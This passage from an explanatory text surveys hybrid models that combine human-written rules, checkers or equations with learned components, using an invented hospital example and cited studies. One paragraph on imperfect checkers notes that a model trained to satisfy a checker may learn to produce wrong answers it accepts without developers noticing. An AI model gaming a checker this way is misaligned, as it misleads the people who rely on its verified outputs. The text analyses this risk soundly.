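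Automatic methods can also choose bad concepts or detect them wrongly. In one restaurant review from the adaptive-correction study, the model gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review did not mention. The method flagged that concept for checking, so that a person could reduce its weight and get the correct rating. Some concepts may also help a model for reasons unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), removing 13 clearly irrelevant concepts cut a linear bottleneck's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%.

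*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) trains a network that learns its own concept dimensions instead of taking them from people or a language model. This saves the work of writing a list of concepts, but somebody then has to find out what each dimension means before a doctor could correct it.

People can keep more control by writing the questions themselves. Skirzyński and colleagues describe "typed decision models", in which a developer writes a fixed set of questions and a rule that turns the answers into an action, and a language model only answers the questions. The hospital could use one to search referral letters with the question "Does this patient have a history of asthma?" and add a point for a yes. This might have helped the patient who never mentioned her asthma, if an earlier doctor had written it down. The language model could also make mistakes, such as answering yes because the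 letter said that the patient's mother had asthma. But the doctors would still have written the question and the score, and they could check the answer against the letter in seconds.

### Putting expert knowledge in at other points

Experts can also define the inputs and leave the decision to a learned model, which reverses the order of the hospital's tool. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, did this with the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-west France. They divided the vessels' tracks into three-hour episodes, since three hours is usually long enough to recognise trawling or anchoring. They described each episode by nine features that an expert would find meaningful, such as the median speed, how much the path twists and the distance to the nearest port. They used maps and other graphics to check whether the features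 separated the kinds of movement, and revised the features when they did not. A random forest trained on the nine features sorted episodes into six kinds of movement with 98% accuracy.

That figure may be somewhat too high. A new episode started every hour, so neighbouring episodes share two of their three hours, and a random split into training and test data would put nearly identical episodes in both. The figure also doesn't show how much the experts' features contributed and how much the forest did.

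In a second study, on Covid-19 in Spanish provinces, the researchers used knowledge of the disease to decide how far back the model's input data should go. Changes in people's movements take about three weeks to affect the number of recorded cases, and the researchers added another three weeks so that trends would be visible. In both studies, an expert can understand every input but cannot follow how hundreds of trees combine them. A doctor who corrected an input would get a new answer but couldn't work out why it had changed.

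Another option is to train a model on experts' reasons as well as on the right answers. In a method called TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), each training example has a label and a code for the reason, and the model learns to predict both. This requires somebody to supply a reason for every example. Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, reduce this work by using rules to assign the codes. They tried it on predicting which customers will leave a company. An algorithm found rules for customers who were likely to stay, and experts wrote rules for customers at risk of leaving, such as those who paid late. Customers who fitted neither kind of rule got a default code.

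The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if both the label and the reason were right. The system scored 75.2% with no expert rules, 90.1% with three and 94.0% with four. A version that relied entirely on eight expert rules scored 92.9%. The algorithm was good at finding broad patterns among customers who stayed but poor at finding the various specific reasons others left. Krukrubo and colleagues conclude that experts should act as "exception handlers" who add a few rules for the cases an algorithm misses, instead of trying to write all the rules.

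This division of labour would be attractive for the hospital, whose doctors could concentrate on exceptions such as asthma, but the evidence for it is thin. The study used one data set, and the difference between four rules and eight is about 22 of the 2,000 test customers. The versions also appear to use different lists of reasons, and a shorter or simpler list is easier to predict, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Because rules assigned the reasons, a high score partly shows that the model learned to reproduce those rules.

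A reason in this system also differs from a concept in a bottleneck because the model outputs the reason together with the label, and the label does not depend on it. If a manager knew that a customer had paid on time, she could cross out the reason "late payment", but the model would still predict that the customer would leave.

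## Combining case by case: readable rules answer some cases or check the learned part's answers

In a concept bottleneck, every patient passes through both the network and the score. Designers can instead divide the work patient by patient. Simple rules could settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a black box. Or the black box could propose an answer for every patient, and a human-written checker could reject bad answers.

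### Rules that answer the cases they cover

Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, add rules to an existing black box. Their hybrid rule set contains positive rules and negative rules. The system tries the positive rules first and answers yes if any fits the case. If none fits, it tries the negative rules and answers no if any of those fits. A case that fits no rule goes to the black box. In a hospital where "yes" means admission, this order is cautious, because a patient who fits both kinds of rule is admitted.

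The rules' coverage, which Wang and Lin call transparency, is the share of cases they decide. When a rule decides a patient's case, it is the whole reason for the answer, so she needs no post-hoc explanation. Otherwise, she can find out only that no rule applied to her.

An algorithm chooses the set of rules $R$ that minimises

$$\Lambda(R) = \ell(R) + \alpha_1\,\Omega(R) - \alpha_2\,E(R)$$

Here $\ell$ is the share of cases the whole hybrid gets wrong, $\Omega$ is the total number of conditions in the rules, and $E$ is the coverage. The user sets $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to weight simplicity and coverage. Suppose $\alpha_1$ is 0.001 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.05, and a new rule with two conditions would cover another 10% of patients but raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The objective changes by 0.002 + 0.002 − 0.005 = −0.001, so the rule is worth adding. If $\alpha_2$ were 0.03, it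 would not be. Simplicity aside, an $\alpha_2$ of 0.05 means that the hospital would accept one extra mistake for every 20 more patients who get a readable answer. The hospital has to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, because data can't settle it.

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, points out that extreme settings produce either a fully readable model or a plain black box. At settings in between, the algorithm starts with no rules and repeatedly adds or removes one, sometimes accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck. It needs the black box's answers but no access to its workings, so a hospital could add rules to a commercial product whose maker keeps the formula secret.

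Wang and Lin tested the method on US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. AdaBoost, a black box that combines many small models, was right in 85.6% of cases. The hybrid, which put two rules in front of AdaBoost, was right in 85.0%, and the rules covered 71.6% of people. One rule predicts a lower income for anyone with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The other predicts a lower income for unmarried people aged 41 or under who work fewer than 40 hours a week and have no capital gains. Neither rule predicts a high income, so every such prediction came from AdaBoost.

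The effect of coverage on accuracy varied between data sets. On the census records, accuracy hardly changed until the rules covered about half of the people. On a survey of young people exposed to violence, it rose slightly when readable models took 80% of the cases but dropped quickly beyond that. On data about shopping coupons and police searches, it fell steadily as coverage grew.

A hybrid can also be worse than a model that is readable throughout. Wang and Lin used records of 12,907 patients to predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. A linear model with 19 weights ranked the patients by risk better than some of the hybrids, whose rules had about as many conditions and covered less than half of the patients. A doctor willing to read 19 weights would have no reason to choose those hybrids.

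Wang and Lin also use a weighted sum with two thresholds as the readable part. It answers yes above the upper threshold and no below the lower one, and the black box handles everything in between. The invented hospital could use its doctors' score this way, admitting patients with 4 points or more, sending home those with 0 or 1, and using a black box for those with 2 or 3. That readable part would be human-authored, whereas the weights and thresholds in Wang and Lin's experiments came from data.

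### Training the rules before or after the black box

Wang and Lin train the black box first. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, compare this order with the reverse. Training the black box first means the algorithm can use the black box's answers to pick rules that correct its mistakes. If the rules are learned first, the black box can specialise in the cases they don't cover.

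Ferry and colleagues train the black box on all the cases, because there may be too few leftover cases to train on those alone. They make a mistake on a leftover case count $e^{\alpha}$ times as much as a mistake on a covered one. In their experiments with AdaBoost, setting $\alpha$ to 2, which makes leftover mistakes count about 7.4 times as much, made the black box more accurate on leftover cases 93% of the time. The largest improvement at any setting was 2.27 percentage points.

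Their program, HybridCORELS, extends CORELS, the algorithm that can prove its rule list is the best possible. The user sets a minimum coverage. If the black box comes first, the program looks for the rules $r$ that minimise

$$\frac{m_r + m_b}{n} + \lambda\,|r| + \beta\,u$$

where $m_r$ is the number of mistakes the rules make on the cases they cover, $m_b$ is the number the black box makes on the others, and $n$ is the number of training cases. The number of rules is $|r|$, and $u$ is the share of cases they leave uncovered. The weight $\beta$ is so small that it only breaks ties.

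If the rules come first, there is no black box yet, so $m_b$ is unknown. The program assumes that the black box will get every leftover case right, except where two cases have identical records but different outcomes, since no model could get both right. Either way, the program can prove that no other list scores better. This proof covers only the training data and lists built from the candidate rules (at most 300 in the experiments), and it doesn't show whether the rules make sense.

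The minimum coverage is useful because earlier methods gave users little control over coverage. Ferry and colleagues ran Wang's rule-set method repeatedly with the same settings and got different coverage each time. On the census records, a small change in one setting raised coverage from 0 to about 50%. A hospital that had promised readable answers to at least half of its patients would need more predictable coverage.

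Ferry and colleagues tested both orders on the same census task and on employment records for 203,358 people in Texas. With all three types of black box they tried, the rules could cover about 70% of people in both data sets while the hybrid stayed as accurate as the black box alone.

The third data set was 6,150 criminal records from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. One hybrid placed three rules in front of a random forest. The rules predicted no new offence for people aged 30 or over with either no prior crimes or one to three, and a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. They covered 42.7% of people, and the hybrid was right in 68.1% of cases, more often than the forest alone. Most such improvements appeared when the rules came first.

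### The sweet spot

Ferry and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why using rules for some cases might work better than using no rules at all. A model is more likely to fit its training data by luck when there are many possible models to choose from and few training cases to rule out the bad ones. Simple rules can be learned from fewer cases than a black box because they are chosen from a much smaller set of possible models.

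Let $C$ be the coverage, $M$ the number of training cases, $|H_s|$ the number of possible simple models and $|H_c|$ the number of possible complex ones. Suppose that developers already know which region to give to the rules, and that some hybrid of this form makes no mistakes. Then the probability that a hybrid with a perfect training score has a true error rate above $\epsilon$ is at most

$$(1-|H_c|)\,C^M + (1-|H_s|)(1-C)^M + |H_c|\big((1-C)e^{-\epsilon} + C\big)^M + |H_s|\big(Ce^{-\epsilon} + 1 - C\big)^M$$

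With partial coverage and plenty of data, the first two terms are negligible. The third covers the risk of choosing a bad black box, and it grows with coverage because the black box has fewer cases to learn from. The fourth covers the risk of choosing bad rules, and it shrinks with coverage. Their sum is smallest at an intermediate level of coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call the "sweet spot".

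With 500 training patients, a thousand possible simple models, a billion complex ones and an $\epsilon$ of 10%, the chance of an error rate above 10% is at most about 0.05% at 30% coverage and about 2.6% at 50% coverage. At 10% or 70% coverage, the formula gives a number greater than 1, which guarantees nothing. A larger collection of complex models would lower the coverage that gives the tightest guarantee, and more training data would raise that coverage.

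This is a weak reason to expect a sweet spot in practice. The argument assumes that some hybrid makes no mistakes, which rules out noise, and medical records contain a lot of noise. The formula also gives only a loose upper limit on the error, so the coverage that minimises the limit may not minimise the error itself. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to try several levels of coverage and measure the results. In their experiments, a clear sweet spot appeared on the criminal records but not on the other two data sets.

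### Trees that pass on difficult cases

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch, called a leaf. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) describes trees in which some leaves pass the case to a black box instead. The simplest method is to grow an ordinary tree and then decide for each leaf whether to pass its cases on. Suppose 100 training patients reach a leaf, and the tree is wrong about 12 of them and the black box about 6. If the developers count each patient passed on as 0.05 of a mistake, the total for the black box is 6 + 5 = 11, which is less than 12, so the leaf passes its patients on. At 0.1 of a mistake per patient, the total would be 16, and the tree would keep them.

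The researchers built two more elaborate methods that take the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 data sets, the average error rates of the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another. Schwartz and colleagues show mathematically that the elaborate methods have a limited advantage when the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. On artificial data where its accuracy varied greatly, those methods did better.

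They also put such a tree at the end of a concept bottleneck for the 200 bird species. It matched the accuracy of a bottleneck whose second step was a neural network with about 60,000 adjustable values, and it classified 57% of the pictures itself. A black box classified the rest directly from the image. For those pictures, correcting a concept changes the answer only if it moves the picture to a different leaf.

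*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees in a row. Each tree passes the cases it finds difficult to the next, and only cases that no tree will decide reach the black box. The paper, which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that single trees match black boxes mainly on noisy data and fall short elsewhere. On California housing data, a single tree was 88.9% accurate and the black box 91.0%. The series of trees also reached 91.0% while passing no more than a quarter of cases to the black box. On another data set, it reached only 79.7%, against 82.8% for the black box. To come within two percentage points of the black box on all 25 data sets, the trees had to pass it about 40% of cases.

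Heile and colleagues also describe a problem with training the black box first. It may memorise some of its training cases and so look better on them than any simple rule. The algorithm will then pass similar cases to the black box, which may do badly on new ones. To reduce this risk, they retrain the black box after each tree, giving the most weight to the cases the trees pass to it and some weight to similar ones.

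### Who gets the readable answers

A small loss of accuracy can give too favourable an impression of the rules. Suppose the hospital has rules that cover 60% of its patients and give the right advice for 95.0% of them. The black box would be right for 95.5% of the same patients, and it is right for 80% of the rest. The accuracy of the hybrid is

$$0.6 \times 95.0\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 89.0\%$$

The black box alone would score 89.3%, so using readable rules for 60% of patients lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. But the rules may cover only the easy cases. Among 1,000 patients, the hybrid makes 110 mistakes, and 80 of them concern the 400 patients left to the black box, whose reasoning nobody can follow. If the rules had to decide for those patients too and were right about 70% of them, overall accuracy would fall another 4 points, to 85.0%.

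The figures could also mislead someone who compares the two parts directly. The rules are right for 95% of their patients and the black box for 80% of its own, even though the black box is the better model on both groups. The gap can be even larger in real hybrids, where Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on the cases it receives can be more than ten times the simple model's rate on the others.

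If the hospital wants readability to reduce the work of auditing the tool, rules that cover the easy cases help a great deal. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could certify the rules once and then regularly review only the black box's decisions. But if the hospital wants to help doctors with difficult patients, those are the cases where the rules help least.

The rules in these experiments also came from algorithms rather than experts, and they do not always look like reasons. Two of the rule lists that Ferry and colleagues print for the Texas records begin by predicting that older women are not employed. That may be accurate on average, but an employment office could hardly give it to a woman as the reason for its decision.

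The asthma pattern would be especially dangerous here. These algorithms search for rules that are short and accurate, and "patients with asthma are at low risk" is both on the old pneumonia records. Deleting the rule would only send asthmatic patients to the black box, which has probably learned the same pattern. To protect them, the doctors would have to write a rule such as "admit anyone with asthma and pneumonia" and put it ahead of all the others.

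Some groups of patients may also get readable answers more often than others. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are under 65 and the rules cover 80% of them, but only 30% of the 400 older patients. Overall coverage is still 60%, but most older patients get advice from the black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this inequality as the difference between the highest and lowest coverage of any group, here 50 percentage points. They tested four hybrid methods on three data sets and found substantial differences when both parts of the hybrid handled many cases. Limiting the difference during training reduced accuracy only slightly. They also found that whether a person gets a readable answer can depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good hybrids.

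### A learned part proposes and a written checker decides

In the second arrangement, the learned part attempts every case, and people write a program that accepts or rejects its answers. This works well when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Nobody has to understand how the learned part found an answer, because the program tests the answer itself.

Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. A small core program, written by people, confirms that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. For instance, it allows the conclusion "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A neural network can propose thousands of proofs, most of them wrong, and the core program will reject every proof with an invalid step unless the program itself has a fault. In mathematics,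 coherence and correspondence also coincide, because a proof establishes its conclusion exactly when its steps are sound.

AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, relies more on its written part. A program applies hand-written rules of geometry to derive everything it can from the given facts. If that is not enough to prove the result, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram, and the program tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead the program to a false conclusion. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a second version had solved 84% of the geometry problems from 25 years of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 54% for the first. About three-quarters of the problems it left unsolved could not be expressed in its formal language, which covered 88% of the full set.

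Planning programs can work in a similar way. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes having a language model suggest plans and separate programs or human experts check them. In a standard test called Blocksworld, a plan must rearrange stacked blocks one at a time. Readable rules list what each action requires and changes. To check a plan, the program starts from the initial arrangement, confirms that the first action is possible, updates the arrangement and moves on to the next action. It then compares the final arrangement with the goal.

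Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. If the language model's plan starts with picking up B, the checker rejects the plan because A is on top of B. The checker can send that reason back to the model, which might then propose putting A on the table first. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends using a checker both to guide the next attempt and to certify the final plan.

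*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports tests of this arrangement with OpenAI's o1 models on five difficult sets of problems, including long Blocksworld plans and trips to ten cities. The o1 models produced better proposals than earlier language models and seemed to benefit more from the checker's feedback. In some areas, though, a smaller and cheaper model with a checker did as well or better. Without a checker, o1 was unreliable on harder problems and usually produced incoherent plans for problems that had no solution. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones. But a checker can still guarantee each plan it accepts, which a better model alone cannot do.

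The guarantee has limits. Rejecting a hundred bad plans does not show that no good plan exists. The checker also depends on an accurate description of the actions, and *LLMs Can't Plan* suggests that language models could help experts write that description. If they do, somebody has to read it carefully, or the checker may contain the same mistakes as the model whose plans it checks.

### When the checker makes mistakes

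A checker for proofs or Blocksworld plans can be almost perfect, but most checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose that 30% of a model's proposals are right, and that the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are right is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.90$$

or about 90%. The checker has turned a source that is usually wrong into one that is usually right.

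The result depends heavily on how good the proposals are. If 3% of them are right, about 38% of the answers the same checker accepts are right. A developer who measured the checker on easy problems and reported "90% correct" would therefore mislead people who used it on hard ones.

A checker's mistakes matter more when the model makes repeated attempts. With a perfect checker, more attempts can only help. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of being right, 100 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. But if the model cannot solve a problem and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is about a 64% chance that it will accept at least one of 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a model trained to satisfy the checker may learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer it accepts. The share of wrong answers accepted would then rise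 during training, and the developers would not notice unless they had some other way to judge the answers.

### When nobody can write down what is correct

All this requires a written test for whether an answer is right, and the hospital has none for its admission advice. Whether a patient should have gone home depends on what happens to her afterwards and what would have happened if she had been admitted, neither of which a program can look up when she arrives.

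The doctors could use their points score to check the network's advice, rejecting any advice to send home a patient with 3 points or more. But there are only two possible pieces of advice, so a checker that could fully judge both would make the decision by itself, and the network would add nothing. Proofs are different because there are countless possible ones, and testing a proof is far easier than finding one.

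The doctors could still write partial checks, such as "never send home a patient with low blood oxygen". Suppose the network gives wrong advice to 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those mistakes break a written rule. If the checker catches these 20 and rejects no good advice, 900 of the remaining 980 recommendations are right, or about 92% instead of 90%. This improvement is worth having, especially if the 20 mistakes are the most dangerous ones. But advice that passes the check can still be wrong in ways the written rules don't cover.

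A test can also be precise and still miss what people meant. When Lean divides the whole number 7 by 2, it can give 3, because whole-number division drops the remainder. A mathematician who forgets this may write a different statement from the one she intended, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. The hospital would have the same problem if it used a language model to plan how to move patients between wards. A checker could confirm that no bed had two patients and that infectious patients had their own rooms. But it would accept a plan that moved a dying patient at three in the morning, unless someone had written a rule against it.

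A person can replace the checker, but only if they can recognise a right answer. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* questions the value of having a person guide the model when that person cannot verify the answer. In some tasks a simulator can test a proposal instead, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. For example, a simulator built from the old records would predict that the asthmatic patients with pneumonia would do well at home.

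## Combining by addition: a human theory with a learned correction

Scientists often have an equation that is nearly right. The equation for a frictionless pendulum, for example, describes a real one well until friction has noticeably shortened its swings. A designer can keep such an equation and train a learned component to supply what it leaves out. Every case then goes through both parts, and the system adds their outputs:

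$$y = f(x; a) + h(x)$$

This is the engineers' grey-box formula without its noise term. The theory $f$ contains one or more numbers $a$ that people estimate from data, and the learned component $h$ predicts the residual, or what the theory fails to predict. Researchers in robotics, health care and weather forecasting combine theories and networks in this or similar ways.

If the system changes over time, $y$ is often its rate of change, and a computer predicts the system's future states by adding up many small steps. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that earlier hybrids trained a network on the difference between measurements and the results of a physical simulation. Later ones put the network inside the equations, where it affects every step.

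### Why good predictions do not show that the theory is right

Suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for every kilogram. Researchers who don't know this hang weights of 1, 2 and 3 kg on it and measure stretches of 2.3, 4 and 6.3 cm. Warmth in the room added 0.3 cm to the first and last measurements, but the researchers haven't noticed. Their theory predicts a stretch of $f = ax$ for a weight $x$, and a network learns a correction to add to it.

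| Slope $a$ | Correction needed at 1, 2 and 3 kg | Sum of squared corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3, 4, 6.3 | 60.98 |
| 1 | 1.3, 2, 3.3 | 16.58 |
| 2 (true) | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 2.086 | 0.21, −0.17, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −2.7, −6, −8.7 | 118.98 |

Every row fits the measurements perfectly, even though the theory contributes nothing at a slope of 0 and the network mostly works to cancel the theory's error at a slope of 5. Testing the hybrid on a 2.5 kg weight probably wouldn't show which slope is right either, because a flexible network can learn any of these corrections about equally well.

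The slope matters more outside the range of the data. If each correction stays at the value it has at 3 kg, the hybrid with a slope of 2 predicts a stretch of 20.3 cm for a 10 kg weight, and the one with a slope of 5 predicts 41.3 cm.

*Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* proves a general version of this result. A flexible enough network can make the training errors for any two values of the theory's parameters arbitrarily close. In one experiment, a hybrid model of a pendulum under an unknown controller predicted new data well whatever parameter value the theory used.

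*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated nerve cells. The researchers deliberately put wrong values into the known part of the model. Without the network's correction, these values drastically changed the timing, height and frequency of the cell's electrical spikes. With the network, they mainly made training less reliable. Whenever training succeeded, the network compensated for the wrong values and the hybrid matched the true voltages accurately, so the successful fits alone gave no reason to doubt those values.

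### Keeping the correction small

An obvious way to choose a slope is to prefer the smallest correction. If size means the sum of squares, only one slope will do:

$$a = \frac{1 \times 2.3 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 6.3}{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{29.2}{14} \approx 2.09$$

This answer is unique but still wrong. The warm room added more stretch at 3 kg than at 2 kg, so a slightly steeper line can fit part of the extra stretch, and that part is wrongly counted as the spring's. If the extra stretches had been 0.3, 0 and −0.1 cm, the rule would have given exactly 2, because $1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0 + 3 \times (-0.1) = 0$. More measurements would not remove the error if their extra stretches repeated the original pattern.

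Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, apply the rule to systems that change over time. Their method, APHYNITY, solves

$$\min_{a,\,h} \|h\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dx}{dt} = f(x;a) + h(x)$$

The method searches for the smallest correction that still reproduces the observed motion. Training starts with a modest weight on forecasting errors and raises it in proportion to the errors that remain. Yin and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if a single allowed theory is closest to the true behaviour. That condition holds, for example, when the theory is a weighted sum of fixed terms.

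They tested the method on simulated data, so they knew the true parameters. The three systems were a pair of substances that spread out and react with each other, a damped wave, and a damped pendulum. For each system they tried an incomplete theory and a complete one, and also trained a network with no limit on its size. The table gives the average error in the estimated parameters.

| Theory | Theory alone | With an unrestricted network | With APHYNITY |
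|---|---|---|---|
| Two substances, reactions left out | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Two substances, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Wave, damping left out | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Wave, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum, friction left out | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

The incomplete theories did badly alone because their parameters had to make up for the missing terms. For example, the pendulum's estimated period absorbed some of the effect of friction. Adding a network, even an unrestricted one, removed most of this error, and limiting the network's size made a smaller difference.

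The limit mattered more when the theory was already complete. In that case, an unrestricted network raised the parameter error for the two substances from 0.17% to 25.4%. The hybrid still forecast much more accurately than the purely learned models, and its correction was tiny, with a squared size of 0.015, compared with 67 for APHYNITY when the reactions were missing. So a very small correction can hide a large error in a parameter, perhaps because the true parameters here were small (between 0.001 and 0.005).

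APHYNITY also forecast better than either the incomplete theory or a network alone on all three systems. The size of its correction is a rough measure of how much the theory leaves out. For the pendulum, the squared size of the correction was 132 when the theory omitted friction and 8.5 when it included friction.

The bias from the spring example can still occur. Friction depends on a pendulum's speed, which is almost uncorrelated with its position over a full swing, so little of the friction ends up in the rule's estimate of gravity. But the swings shrink over time, which creates a slight correlation and may explain part of the remaining 4% error.

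### Comparing penalties before choosing one

Researchers might prefer a small correction, or they might expect the theory and the correction to be uncorrelated or to contribute equally. Takeishi and Kalousis argue that researchers should find out how such a preference affects the answer before interpreting the theory's parameters.

They do this by training one network on randomly drawn parameter values, which it receives as an extra input, so that it learns a suitable correction for each. The researchers can then plot any penalty against the parameters without retraining. For the spring, a plot of squared size against slope would have a single low point at 2.09.

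In one example, the data follow $\sin x + \cos x$ plus noise, and the theory is $a\sin(x + c)$. The correction is smallest when $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $c = \pi/4$, because the theory then reproduces the whole curve and the network has nothing to add. If the correction only has to be uncorrelated with the theory, many pairs of values are about equally good, and ordinary training would end up at one of them more or less at random.

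Takeishi and Kalousis also simulated a system of two substances much like the one Yin and colleagues used. The size penalty had a clear low point, but not at the true parameters. The product of the size and correlation penalties had several low points, including one at the true parameters. They do not recommend using the product, because with real data nobody would know which low point to trust. The size penalty had come within 2.3% of the truth in the APHYNITY experiment, so success on one simulation is weak evidence about another, even a similar one.

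With real measurements, the plots can at least show which estimates to treat with caution. Takeishi and Kalousis fitted a standard predator-prey equation plus a network to counts of algae and the tiny animals that eat them. The penalty hardly changed with the algae's growth rate, so they advise against interpreting that estimate straight away. The size of the correction also varied over time, and the equation explained the second half of one test series better than the first.

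### Fitting the theory first

Another way to protect the theory is to fit it first and then freeze it. In *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026), an algorithm picks a short equation from a library of candidate terms, and the researchers fix its coefficients before they train a network on the remaining errors. The network's last layer starts at zero, so training begins from the equation's own predictions. (The equation is readable, but people wrote only the library.)

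For the spring, fitting in stages gives 2.09 again, because fitting the line first is the same calculation as minimising the squared correction. For systems that change over time, the two methods can give very different results. When the incomplete theory of the two substances was fitted alone, its parameters were 67.6% wrong, and freezing them would have made that error permanent. Yin and colleagues object to two-stage methods because the theory and the correction cannot adjust to each other.

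Freezing the theory's numbers makes more sense when they come from a separate source. If a laboratory had measured the spring at a constant temperature and found a slope of 2, the researchers could fix that value, and the network would learn the true residual.

### Newer remedies and their limits

When an algorithm chooses the equation's terms, limiting the correction's size may not be enough. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, start from the case where people have already chosen the terms. If training penalizes the squared size of $h$ with strength $\lambda$, the best network supplies a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of whatever the theory leaves over. The remaining cost is

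$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\|y - f\|^2$$

This is smallest at the ordinary least-squares fit whatever the penalty strength $\lambda$, so the spring's slope would always be 2.09.

To keep an equation short, however, an algorithm usually penalizes large coefficients, which shrinks the useful ones too. Suppose the truth is the sum of two unrelated terms in the library, so both coefficients should be 1. With a size penalty of 1 on the network and a coefficient penalty of 0.2, the best solution gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 and the network supplies another 0.1 of each, so the network learns part of what the equation could have explained alone.

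OrthoReg instead penalizes any overlap between the network's output and the terms in the library. Richter and Kilbertus report that this recovered the equations better on standard test systems and improved predictions outside the training conditions. In the spring example, though, the true residual overlaps with the theory, so requiring no overlap would leave the slope uncorrected at 2.09 again.

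Penalties on the size of the correction are also hard to design when the theory and the network are not simply added. The network for lake temperatures, for example, received the physical model's output as one of its inputs, so there is no separate correction to keep small. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) suggests a method for any arrangement. It assumes that a network can make up for a wrong theory only if the network's values are very finely tuned. Training therefore looks for values that still work well after a small change. At each step, the program finds a small change to the values that makes the errors worse, works out how to improve the model from there, and applies that improvement to the original values. Takeishi reports that this helped estimate the theory's parameters in experiments, but acknowledges that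 the assumption won't hold for every problem.

How serious the problem is depends partly on where the network sits in the equations. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) describes broad classes of hybrid in which the data cannot determine the learned function. In theory, such hybrids are equivalent to models that contain no human knowledge. Loman and Baker are more optimistic in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025). In the chemical reaction models they studied, replacing part of a model with a learned function sometimes made the model hardly any harder to determine from data. Researchers therefore need to check their own model instead of relying on a general rule.

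Extra knowledge about the residual can help more than any penalty. Suppose the researchers know that only temperature affects the residual and that the room was equally warm for the 1 kg and 3 kg measurements. Both stretches then include the same correction, so the slope is $(6.3 - 2.3)/(3 - 1) = 2$, which is the correct value. Takeishi mentions methods that use similar information, such as the fact that the theory and the network depend on different inputs, or a few direct measurements of what the theory alone should predict.

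### Partially interpretable estimators

People can use the same arrangement without a scientific theory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, replace the theory with an additive model, which gives each input its own readable effect. A black box made of many decision trees then adds one number for the way the inputs interact:

$$F(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x)$$

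In PIE, the readable effects $\pi_j$ are the "pie values" and the black box's contribution $\kappa$ is the "crust". Unlike explainable boosting machines, which show each pairwise interaction separately, PIE combines all the interactions into a single number that nobody can break down.

The additive model gave the invented patient a total of −1.55 on the log-odds scale, or a 17.5% risk of death. PIE would replace the 0.1 for the combination of her age and low blood oxygen with a crust of, say, 0.4, raising the total to −1.25, or a risk of about 22%. A doctor can question the asthma effect but can't tell where the 0.4 comes from.

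PIE trains both parts together, alternating between small updates to the readable effects and new trees for the black box. One penalty removes inputs that contribute little to the readable part, and another limits the trees. Wang and colleagues tested PIE on eight data sets, five of which are shown in the table. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The last column gives the share of PIE's explained variation that its readable part explains alone.

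| Data | Additive model alone | PIE | XGBoost | Readable share of PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.076 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Wine quality | 0.675 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 68% |
| Blogs | 0.595 | 0.492 | 0.371 | 47% |
| Crime | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 24% |
| Energy | 0.833 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 20% |

PIE was roughly as accurate as XGBoost on most of the eight data sets, and it beat explainable boosting machines on seven and equalled them on the eighth. But its readable share was below half on four of the data sets, so the black box often did more than refine the answer.

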